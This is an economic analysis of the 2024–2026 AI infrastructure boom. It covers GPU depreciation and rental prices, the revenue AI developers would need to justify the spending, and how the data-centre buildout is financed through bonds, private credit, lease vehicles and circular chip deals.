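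Cooper's reply answers the accusation of fraud well, but an honest estimate can still be wrong. Cooper worries more about American accounting rules, which do not require companies to depreciate each major part of an asset separately. If a $100 million building includes $40 million of cooling equipment that lasts ten years, and the rest lasts 20, depreciating the two parts separately produces an expense of $7 million a year. A company that depreciates the whole building over 20 years records only $5 million a year.

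### What happens to old chips

AI chips seldom wear out within three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces a widely repeated failure rate of 9 per cent a year to a Meta paper that counted interruptions to a training run. Most of the memory errors that cause such interruptions need only a restart. On the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, technicians replaced six of 1,056 Nvidia chips, a rate below 1 per cent a year, though they had tracked the newer chips for less than five months.

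Cloud companies also keep offering old chips for a long time. Microsoft stopped offering Nvidia's V100 in 2025, eight years after it launched. But cloud companies keep buying a chip for years after it launches, so this doesn't show that a typical V100 worked for eight years.

*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that the fact that old chips still run doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off. Rental prices are better evidence of what an old chip can earn. Amazon first rented out the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, at $4.10 an hour. By September 2026 it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18 per cent a year. Zeoli puts the cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, so a six-year-old A100 still brought in roughly three times its running cost. In August 2026, the neocloud CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until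 2029.

The A100's successor, the H100, lost value faster at first and then partly recovered. It rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. The rate for one-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 but had risen to $2.35 by March 2026.

Zeoli estimates what an H100 would have earned if bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70 per cent of the time. After running costs, it would have brought in $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. Three more years at about $12,000 a year would bring the total to roughly $101,000. The buyer would have recovered the cost in a little over a year, so whether the chip lasts three years or six affects only the size of the profit.

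A later buyer has far less room for error. A $40,000 chip might start at $2.75 an hour, the H100's spot price (for immediate rental) in September 2026, and lose 18 per cent of its rent each year, as the A100 did. With the same running costs and hours, it would earn about $34,700 in three years, less than it cost, and about $50,500 in six. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, the six-year earnings would be worth about $41,100 at the time of purchase, so the chip would barely pay off even if it lasted the full six years.

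Straight-line depreciation makes a fast-growing fleet look more profitable than it will later, because chips earn most when they are new. The 2023 buyer, using a six-year life, would record $6,667 of depreciation every year. That is about a fifth of the chip's cash earnings in the first year but over half in the sixth. In Zeoli's model, depreciation takes 31 per cent of a fleet's cash earnings when the fleet grows by 50 per cent a year, and 40 per cent when it stops growing. Margins would therefore shrink when growth slowed, even if every chip lasted six years.

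A chip can also be worth replacing while it still earns more than it costs to run. Many sites have a fixed supply of power, and getting more can take years. If the same power can run either ten old chips that each earn $1 an hour after running costs, or five new ones that each earn $5, switching adds $15 an hour. At 70 per cent use, that is about $92,000 a year, so five new chips at $40,000 each would pay for themselves in a little over two years. Old chips will tend to last longer where power is plentiful or new chips are hard to get.

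New chips were hard to get for much of 2026, which probably increased demand for older ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reported that customers were renting 90 per cent of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74 per cent in March, while spot rents rose by 20 per cent. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it benefits from interest in this market. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data company Silicon Data, reported that spot rents for Nvidia's newer B200 rose by 28 per cent between May and November, a larger rise than for the H100 or A100.

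The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, however, described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. Advertised rents can also differ a good deal from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the typical advertised rent in mid-October at $3.53 an hour, 29 per cent above the rent in completed deals. The rental data are strong evidence that chips don't become worthless after three years. But they come from a period of shortage, so they can't show what a six-year-old chip would earn during a glut.

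### Will greater efficiency leave chips idle?

In the 1990s, better optics multiplied what each fibre could carry and left much of the new cable unused. Better software could have a similar effect on AI chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36,000 chips today would take 6,000 in one year and 1,000 in two.

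Whether this leaves chips idle depends on how much more people use AI as it gets cheaper. Let k be the yearly gain in efficiency, and suppose that it lowers the price of a task by the same factor. If use then grows by a factor of k to the power ε, where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, the number of chips needed changes by a factor of

k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

When ε is 1, use grows as fast as efficiency and the need for chips stays the same. If efficiency rises sixfold and ε is 1.2, use grows about 8.6-fold and companies need 43 per cent more chips. If ε is 0.8, use still grows more than fourfold, but they need 30 per cent fewer. After three years at those rates, they would need nearly three times as many chips with an ε of 1.2, and about a third as many with an ε of 0.8. A fairly small difference in how customers respond therefore determines whether there is a shortage or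 a glut, and a glut is possible even when use grows very fast.

Rising rents suggest that demand for computing grew faster than supply during much of 2026, even though companies were installing chips at a record pace. Meta also seems to expect its chips to stay busy. In October it raised the lower end of its spending forecast and predicted that its Muse AI model would become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that happens, though, people would have to use Muse more than ten times as much to keep the same chips busy.

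Ho and colleagues' estimate is an imperfect guide to this question because it concerns the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and the cost of running a finished model can fall faster or slower. Developers can also use the saving to train a better model instead of buying fewer chips, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models and developers can pay for those runs. Telecom carriers had no comparable use for their spare capacity.

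Better software can also keep old chips useful, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026. For example, some newer models need less calculation because they use only a small part of the model for each word. Ornn calculates that on one such model, gpt-oss-120b, an A100 running at full capacity produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) for $0.12 in rent, compared with $0.27 on an H100. The result combines tests that different companies ran on different set-ups, and it depends on the A100's low rent. On an older model that uses all its parts for each word, the two chips cost about the same per token.

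If chips end up idle, their owners will be worse off than the owners of dark fibre were, because fibre left unused for five years could still carry traffic afterwards. The H100 in Zeoli's example earns half of its six-year income in the first two years, so an owner who left it idle for that time could never recover most of that money.

### What would remain after a bust

Suppose the companies spend $755 billion in one year, split as before, and AI demand then collapses. If the chips are depreciated over five years, the assets would still have a book value (cost minus depreciation so far) of about $438 billion after three years. After five years it would be $227 billion, or 30 per cent of the original cost, all of it in structures. Buyers might pay much less than book value.

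For the first few years after a bust, the main thing left would be cheap computing. An owner who cannot recover the price of a chip will still rent it out for anything above its running cost, as telecom carriers did with spare capacity. If the rent for an A100 fell close to $0.40 an hour, users would pay less than half what they paid in September 2026. Small companies and university researchers who could not afford chips during the boom could use them to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. The chips might also stay in service longer than in a boom, since fewer new ones would need their space and power. But the supply would shrink as chips failed, unless rents rose enough to pay for replacements.

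The buildings would last longer than the chips, but a new owner would need to re-equip them. If the chips in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus had worn out, the new owner would get structures that had cost $2.6 billion but would have to spend another $5.6 billion, at today's prices, to equip them again. The owner could do this a few racks at a time, much as carriers added equipment to dark fibre. Van Nieuwerburgh warns, however, that later chips may need more power and cooling than the building can supply, which would make it expensive to convert.

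Grid connections may be the easiest part to reuse. They can take several years to obtain, and they do not depend on which chips are in the building. A cloud company could use one for ordinary computing, and a factory that needs a lot of power might also want the site. The chance of reuse depends heavily on location. Developers can train models far from users, so they often choose sites for cheap and plentiful power, while services that must respond quickly work better near large cities. The owner of a campus near a large city could probably find another tenant, but a remote training site might appeal mainly to other AI developers, few of whom would be looking for space after a bust.

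## Do paying users justify the spending on AI infrastructure?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, more than five times as much as a year earlier. Their customers mostly buy AI to use it. But on fairly ordinary assumptions, revenue would have to be nearly four times as high to pay for the equipment that companies will have bought by the end of 2026.

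### A product that customers cannot hoard

A person who paid a collector's price for a Beanie Baby needed someone else to pay more for it later. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling tokens and the rest from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers pay for tokens as a model processes them, so they can't hold tokens until the price rises, and they have nothing to resell except the finished work. The final users of AI can therefore hardly be buying to resell.

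Even when customers pay for AI because they use it, there can be speculation among the companies that supply them. A neocloud that reserves chips for three years can rent them to someone else if rents go up, and people can buy shares in any of these companies only to resell them.

A company might pay for AI because its rivals do, find that it helps little, and cancel. Repeat purchases are better evidence that AI is useful than first ones, because few companies keep spending heavily on something that does nothing for them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left. About 250 customers had each spent $10 million or more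 over the past year, and more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000.

### Who sold what to whom

Anthropic's figures in the table come from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures are those it gave investors, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) compiles the results of the three largest cloud businesses.

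| July–September 2026 | Revenue ($ billions) | Growth from a year earlier | Operating profit or loss ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | 1,127% | –0.6 |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | nearly 200% | –13.5 |
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | – |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |

Microsoft does not publish Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars, so the Azure figure appears to be a quarter of the annual rate the company gave. The cloud units also sell a great deal of ordinary storage and computing. Google's total includes its office software and sales of its own AI chips (Sean, 2026, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*).

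Adding up the whole column would count some money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 for a month of Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 for the computing. Together the two companies report $150 of revenue, but only the law firm's $100 came from outside the industry. If Amazon then spends $40 on Nvidia chips, the total reported revenue rises to $190.

Even AI developers don't sell only to final users. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) cites a Reuters report that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers. A large customer may build Claude into its own product, and if it sells that product at a loss, its investors cover part of what it pays for Claude. The neoclouds also rely on a few buyers. In *Customer Concentration, Explained*, Sean (2026) found that CoreWeave got 30 per cent of its revenue from its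 largest customer, and its rival Nebius got 33 per cent from its own largest customer.

The two developers also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's share, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners. In October it told investors that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, after a figure of $70 billion had circulated. Investors had raised OpenAI's figure themselves to make it comparable with Anthropic's, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The higher figure may be closer to what final customers pay, but it is an estimate.

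### Shortages and signed contracts

All three large cloud companies had trouble supplying enough capacity in the autumn of 2026. Amazon told investors that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as it could install it, and Google said it was short of supply. During the telecom bust, by contrast, traffic filled only 5 to 15 per cent of the backbone capacity that was ready to use.

Customers have also signed contracts that run for years. At the end of September Microsoft had a backlog of $677 billion, Amazon about $578 billion and Google $560.8 billion. Google expects to earn just over 55 per cent of its backlog within two years, or about $154 billion a year. That is a quarter more than Google Cloud's annualised revenue at the time, so the business could grow for two years without signing another customer.

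Much of this backlog, however, comes from AI developers who expect to find users later. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, an amount equal to more than a fifth of Google's backlog. Oracle looks more exposed. Neely (2026), in *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk*, passes on the investor Steve Eisman's claim that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog of roughly $600 billion. (Eisman trades on such views, and Neely does not vouch for the figure.)

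Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. It must pay $69.8 billion of this by the end of September 2027, roughly a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. It owes another $378 billion between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. If computing takes half of its revenue, Anthropic will need average revenue of about $232 billion a year over that period, 3.4 times its latest annualized rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments.

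AI developers sign these contracts partly to secure supply. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and told investors that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals. A company facing that price difference has good reason to reserve more long-term capacity than it is sure to need. Cisco's customers also over-ordered in 2000, when they ordered the same routers twice, but they could cancel the extra orders. According to Reuters' report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic can't cancel about 80 per cent of its commitments. That makes the backlog firmer than Cisco's order book was, provided that the AI developers can pay.

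### Signs of weaker demand

Part of the shortage is in finished buildings with power. A chip waiting for a building or for power counts as a sale for Nvidia and as capital expenditure for its owner, but it earns nothing. Sean thinks the handover of powered data centres is the main bottleneck. IREN, a neocloud, reported $200 million of AI revenue for the quarter and postponed until 2027 its target of more than $4 billion a year, which is over five times its current rate, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Delays like these keep rents high for chips that already work, and add to the supply later.

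Some users pay less than it costs to serve them. OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the third quarter, including stock-based pay, and brought in $10 billion. Its costs include research, training new models and serving people who pay nothing, so the shortfall doesn't mean that it loses money on every paying customer. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in August the company's advertising, which is meant to make money from free users, was bringing in only about $1 billion a year.

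Anthropic's customers seem to cover the direct cost of serving them. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44 per cent, which means $100 of sales cost about $56 to provide. In the third quarter, the company made an operating profit of 15 per cent of revenue, excluding share-based pay and a charitable charge. However, training is hard to treat as optional because customers can switch to a better model within weeks.

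Both developers have cut prices. Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters because customers used so much more, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. This puts ε, from the previous section, well above 1, though some of the extra use probably came from better models.

OpenAI's more recent figures are worse. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its internal target. Insiders told the newspaper that customers had not increased their spending, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Some customers may have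 moved to Anthropic or Google, which would hurt OpenAI but not reduce demand for chips. Two months is also too short to establish a trend.

### What users get for their money

Programming is the best-studied use of AI, and it shows why heavy use is an imperfect measure of benefit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the company did not later undo a larger share of them. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the company needed it, because managers had asked for more changes.

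The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). With increases of that size, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

There are several possible reasons. People still have to review code, test it and decide what to build, so writing code faster may just leave more of it waiting for the next stage. Some of the extra work may have improved existing programs in ways that don't show up in a count of releases. Or companies may already have been writing most of the software that anyone wanted. If the later stages are causing the delay, the gains should grow as companies reorganise their work or use AI for those stages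 too, but they may not grow if there is little demand for more software.

A company can still gain from AI if it releases no more software than before. Suppose a programmer costs $150,000 a year and AI saves a fifth of that person's time. That time is worth up to $30,000, so spending $10,000 a year on tokens makes sense if the programmer does something useful with it. But a company that pays for tokens, keeps the same staff and sells nothing extra will eventually question the expense. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) called the signs of higher productivity in the American economy "debatable and not large".

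### The revenue needed to break even

Revenue has to cover the cost of the equipment, and the result depends on what one assumes about four things:

- **Equipment.** From 2024 to 2026 the five largest spenders will have invested about $937 billion more than if they had stayed at their 2022 level. Neoclouds and xAI add about $150 billion, for a total of $1.09 trillion.
- **Cost.** As in the previous section, 60 per cent goes on chips and 40 per cent on structures that last 20 years, and investors require a return of 8 per cent.
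- **Margin.** Of every $100 that customers pay for AI, $50 is left to pay for chips and buildings. Anthropic spent slightly more than half of its revenue on computing in the first nine months of 2026, but some of that covered electricity and the cloud companies' staff.
- **Revenue.** Anthropic and OpenAI together earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate.

If the chips last five years, the equipment has to bring in about $208 billion a year after running costs. Customers would have to pay twice that, or $415 billion a year, 3.9 times what they were paying the two developers. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

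| Life of chips | Yearly income needed ($ billions) | Revenue needed if $40 of every $100 pays for equipment | If $50 does | If $60 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 185 | 463 | 371 | 309 |
| 5 years | 208 | 519 | 415 | 346 |
| 3 years | 297 | 743 | 595 | 496 |

Revenue must therefore grow to between 2.9 and 6.9 times its present level. To reach $415 billion, it would have to grow by 96 per cent a year for two years or 57 per cent a year for three. At the third quarter's growth rate of nearly 50 per cent in three months, it would reach that level in less than a year, but Anthropic warned investors that it does not expect such growth to last.

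The calculation probably overstates the gap in one respect, because it leaves out what customers pay Google, Microsoft and others for AI, and the extra advertising that AI helps companies such as Meta sell. If these came to another $100 billion a year, revenue would only have to double. Counting OpenAI's sales through cloud partners, as investors did, would add about $16 billion.

In another respect the calculation is too favorable, because it assumes that the full $415 billion in revenue arrives from the start. Chips wear out while revenue is catching up. If revenue starts at $108 billion, it has to grow by about 51 per cent a year for five years for the same equipment to earn its 8 per cent. Revenue would then be about $850 billion in the fifth year, and all the money available for equipment would have to pay for chips and buildings bought before 2027, leaving nothing for newer ones.

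The companies plan to keep building after 2026. If they and the neoclouds kept spending at the 2026 pace through 2030, the equipment would need to earn about $716 billion a year, and customers would have to pay $1.4 trillion. Revenue would have to grow by 68 per cent a year for five years. The companies could build less if customers didn't appear, but some of their contracts would make that expensive.

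Amazon and Google already report healthy profits from their cloud units, but these are weak evidence that paying users justify the spending on AI. A company does not start depreciating equipment until it is ready for use, so much of what it bought in 2026 has hardly affected its profits yet. The cloud units also earn money from older services unrelated to AI. And some of their AI customers are paying with money from investors. Those payments count as revenue for a cloud company, but they cannot continue indefinitely.

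Customers would spend $415 billion a year on AI only if it were worth at least that much to them. That is about 1.3 per cent of American GDP, and the customers are spread around the world, so the gain they would need is large but not implausible. It could build up over several years without showing clearly in national statistics.

Investors in AI developers are counting on even more growth. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. That is five to seven times its latest annual rate. When the company went public, investors valued it at nearly twice as much.

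### What the spending itself implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter reason in the opposite direction. They start by assuming that the companies are investing sensibly, and then work out how much more productive AI must have become to make the spending worthwhile. In their model, a company adds equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require:

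α(z/K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

Here K is the amount of equipment, z is productivity, r is the required return and δ is the share of the equipment that wears out each year. α is capital's share of output, set here at one third. If r and δ stay the same, so does the ratio of z to K. A company that wants 2.7 times as much equipment must therefore believe that productivity has also risen by a factor of 2.7.

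The 2.7 comes from the spending figures. The five largest companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment lasts four years and they were only replacing what wore out, they owned four times that, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2,452 billion in total. In the model the companies jump to a new level of equipment, K₁, in the first year, while also replacing $155 billion of the old stock. They then replace a quarter of K₁ in each of the next three years:

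155 + (K₁ − 620) + 0.75K₁ = 2,452

This gives K₁ = $1,667 billion, or 2.69 times the original $620 billion. The required return cancels out, so K₁ is the same whether investors want 10 per cent or 15.

The calculation cannot show that such a remarkable gain has happened, because its only new input is how much the companies spend. If they had planned to spend twice as much only because they feared one another, the same formula would have implied a 4.9-fold rise in productivity, even if nobody had gained anything from AI. An economist who assumed that fibre companies' spending in the late 1990s was rational would likewise have concluded that demand was about to surge.

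Wachter and Wachter accept this. They write that their method identifies the gain that managers believe in, and name two ways in which those managers could be wrong. They may share the same excessive optimism, or each may be building for a market that only one of them can win. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, the implied gain runs from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The companies started from different positions and Oracle is trying to catch up, but if the gain comes from a technology that they all share, these beliefs are hard to reconcile. The total also relies on an estimate of what the companies will spend in 2027. (Managers can err towards caution as well, in which case the true gain would be larger than 2.7-fold.)

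Cloud revenue is an independent check on the model, in which the AI sector's yearly output grows by nearly $1.5 trillion, from about $870 billion before the boom to $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. The annual revenue of the three largest cloud units rose by about $157 billion in the year to September 2026. Revenue is not the same as output, and the companies also use AI in their own products, but most of the gain that would justify the spending has yet to appear in these sales.

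The model also implies a risk to chipmakers. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of no further jump in productivity by 2030 at 25 per cent. In that case, the companies would have all the equipment they wanted and would only replace what wore out, spending about $441 billion a year by 2031. Spending would be less than half of its 2027 level, even though every manager had judged the technology correctly.

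### Two sceptics and what has happened since

The economist Servaas Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the spending cannot pay off, for four reasons. Customers will not pay enough to cover more than $5 trillion of data-centre investment between 2026 and 2030, while the cost of running models rises faster than revenue. Developers will have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete within two or three years. Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections will delay construction, perhaps stretching the time to build a large data centre from two years to seven. And larger models will bring smaller and smaller improvements, because systems that predict text by matching patterns cannot reason reliably. Storm makes an exception for specialised tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, which need far less investment.

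Horan reached much the same conclusion in *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, published in American Affairs in February 2026. By his count, users paid $4 billion for this kind of AI in 2024, and only 3 per cent of people using ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot paid anything. He argued that no ChatGPT upgrade in the previous two years had brought major new benefits, and that AI could take over only low-value work because people had to check everything it produced. He also compared the boom to the rise of Uber, whose investors had sought a huge stock market flotation despite years of losses.

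Later results have weakened claims about what AI cannot do, including the claim that it cannot reason. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent. Mathematics is an even harder test of reasoning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

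Programmers have also gained more than Horan expected. Horan cited a study in which AI made programmers slower, but a later study by He and colleagues found that it had doubled the number of changes they proposed. Still, the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between code and releases gives some support to a weaker version of Horan's argument, that human checking limits how much of AI's work turns into finished products.

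Revenue has exceeded the sceptics' expectations too. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had annualised revenue 27 times what Horan says all users paid in 2024. He treated OpenAI's revenue as a good approximation of the whole industry's, but Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. The small share of people who pay for a chatbot also matters less, because businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. In October, Zitron (2026) still wrote in *AI Had Better Work Out* that companies were investing hundreds of billions to make "single-digit billions of dollars". That figure was by then too low for revenue, but arguably too high for AI developers' profits, since the two largest had a combined operating loss of $14 billion in the third quarter.

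The evidence for Storm's claim that costs rise faster than revenue is mixed. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent, while its costs, excluding stock compensation, rose by about 24 per cent. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent and its costs by 66 per cent, though without the $2 billion charitable charge its costs would have risen at the same rate as its revenue. Storm also expected competition to push prices down, and it has. Old chips have held their value much better than he predicted, at least during a shortage. Construction delays have not stopped the largest companies from spending about $800 billion in 2026.

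The sceptics' financial argument has held up better than their technical one. Horan cited an estimate that the hyperscalers would need more than $2 trillion of revenue by 2030 to justify their plans, which is not far from the $1.4 trillion calculated above for a slower buildout. He also reported that in mid-2025 OpenAI expected its revenue to reach $100 billion in 2028, which would mean about $20 billion in 2026 if it grew at a steady rate. It took in about $22 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But OpenAI had also forecast that it would spend about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in 2026. In the third quarter it spent $2.09, even excluding pay in shares, and it expected to use up $45 billion of cash over the year.

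## Who is paying for the AI buildout, and who would bear the losses?

Until 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Since then their spending has grown faster than that cash, and bondholders, private lenders and pension funds have supplied more of the money. Many people who never decided to invest in AI would therefore lose money if demand for it fell.

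### From cash flow to debt

In May 2026 the bond manager PIMCO reported that forecasters expected the five hyperscalers to spend nearly $690 billion that year, according to International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026). That was 94 per cent of their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after running costs, up from 40 per cent in 2023. These figures imply a 2026 cash flow of about $734 billion. By October the companies planned to spend about $800 billion, so their cash flow would have to beat the May forecast by 9 per cent to cover it. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported in July that Alphabet's free cash flow, what remains after capital expenditure, had turned negative.

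Bonds have filled much of the gap. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, writes in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that the hyperscalers issued about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or around 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

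The table gives Hepp's estimates of outstanding debt. Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The estimate for private credit is the least certain because many of these loans are hard to observe.

| Type of debt | Outstanding ($ billions) | What mainly repays it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | 520 | The company's whole income |
| Project and data-centre loans | 250 | Rent from particular sites |
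| Private credit | 200 | Varies, often rent |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | 60 | Income from a pool of assets |
| Specialist computing firms' loans, mostly secured on chips | 35 | Chip rents, or the sale of the chips |

About half of the $1.07 trillion total is therefore debt that a hyperscaler must repay even if its data centres earn nothing. Repayment of most of the rest depends more directly on AI. The total excludes about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but that haven't started.

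### Using a data centre without owing its debt

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will cost about $27 billion to develop. Funds managed by the private-credit firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture building it and have promised to pay that share of the cost, about $21.6 billion. Meta owns the other 20 per cent and has promised about $5.4 billion. Blue Owl is raising part of its share by selling debt to PIMCO and other investors.

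In these arrangements, the technology company signs a long lease, and the vehicle uses the rent to repay its loans with interest. Because the vehicle is a separate legal entity, most of its debt does not appear among the technology company's own debts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing", because a long-term promise to pay rent is economically much like a promise to repay a loan.

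Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt often pays for 70 to 80 per cent of the buildings and power equipment. Suppose a vehicle borrows $7.5 billion towards a $10 billion data centre, and the tenant leaves when the site is worth only $6 billion. The vehicle's owners lose all their $2.5 billion, and the lenders lose $1.5 billion. If the tenant had guaranteed the site's value, it would have to cover the lenders' loss.

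Who is at risk therefore depends on contract details that outsiders seldom see. The BIS's June 2026 annual report noted that these long leases come with exit clauses, according to 张's *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*. An exit clause protects the technology company's shareholders at the lenders' expense, and a guarantee does the reverse.

### Loans secured on chips

When a neocloud borrows against its chips and stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and sell them. Their resale value depends on what they can still earn. After three years, the $40,000 chip that barely paid off in the earlier example would have remaining earnings worth about $13,800, discounted at 8 per cent. If the lender had advanced $28,000, to be repaid evenly over five years, the neocloud would still owe $11,200, which the chip's value would cover.

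If a glut halved the rent and running costs stayed the same, the chip's remaining earnings would fall by almost three quarters, to about $3,800, and the lender would lose roughly $7,400 of the $11,200. Neoclouds are also most likely to default during a glut, when many lenders might be selling seized chips at once. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) identified a related weakness in chips that lose value faster than their leases run down. It also reported that an earlier worry, that a large volume of loans would fall due together, had eased because developers were refinancing data centres with bonds.

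### A circular deal, step by step

In a circular deal, a supplier puts money into a customer that then buys the supplier's products. A simplified version for AI chips works like this:

1. A chipmaker pays $20 for new shares in a neocloud.
2. The neocloud borrows another $80 from outside lenders, with the chips it is about to buy as security.
3. It buys $100 of chips that cost the chipmaker $40 to make. The chipmaker reports $100 of sales and $60 of profit, and after paying for the shares it has $40 more cash than before.
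4. The neocloud rents out the chips and uses the rent to repay the lenders.
5. The chipmaker promises to pay for any computing the neocloud can't sell, which makes the lenders more willing to lend.

Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia also agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through early 2032.

If the neocloud in the example fails and its shares become worthless, the chipmaker still has its extra $40, unless its promise to buy computing costs more than that. The lenders bear most of the loss. Lucent had less protection in the 1990s because it often lent its customers the whole price of the equipment. A chipmaker's investment is also less likely than a loan to push a struggling customer into bankruptcy, because shares never have to be repaid.

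Whether such a deal inflates demand depends on who uses the chips. If hospitals and software firms rent them at a price that covers the loan, the chipmaker has helped the neocloud grow sooner and taken on some of the risk, which it may well be able to judge better than a bank could. If nobody outside the deal rents the chips, the $100 sale shows only that lenders trusted the chipmaker.

Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave averages about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the hyperscalers' $800 billion of spending, but it could have a much larger effect on borrowing. A neocloud with $20 of its own money can buy $40 of chips if lenders cover half the price, and $100 if they cover 80 per cent. If a supplier's promise reassures lenders enough to make the larger loan, the supplier can more than double its sales to that customer, even if demand from final users does not change.

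Hyperscalers also own stakes in AI developers that have promised to buy computing from them for years to come. Anthropic's revenue covers most of its costs, so the money it pays them comes largely from its customers. OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so more than half of that spending had to come from money it had raised. When a supplier provided part of that money, OpenAI is paying for some of its purchases from that supplier with the supplier's own cash.

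BIS officials warned in June that very little is often disclosed about the terms of such deals and that companies might pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders have each lent $80 against the same $100 of chips, each loan appears to be fully covered, but together the lenders are owed $60 more than the chips are worth.

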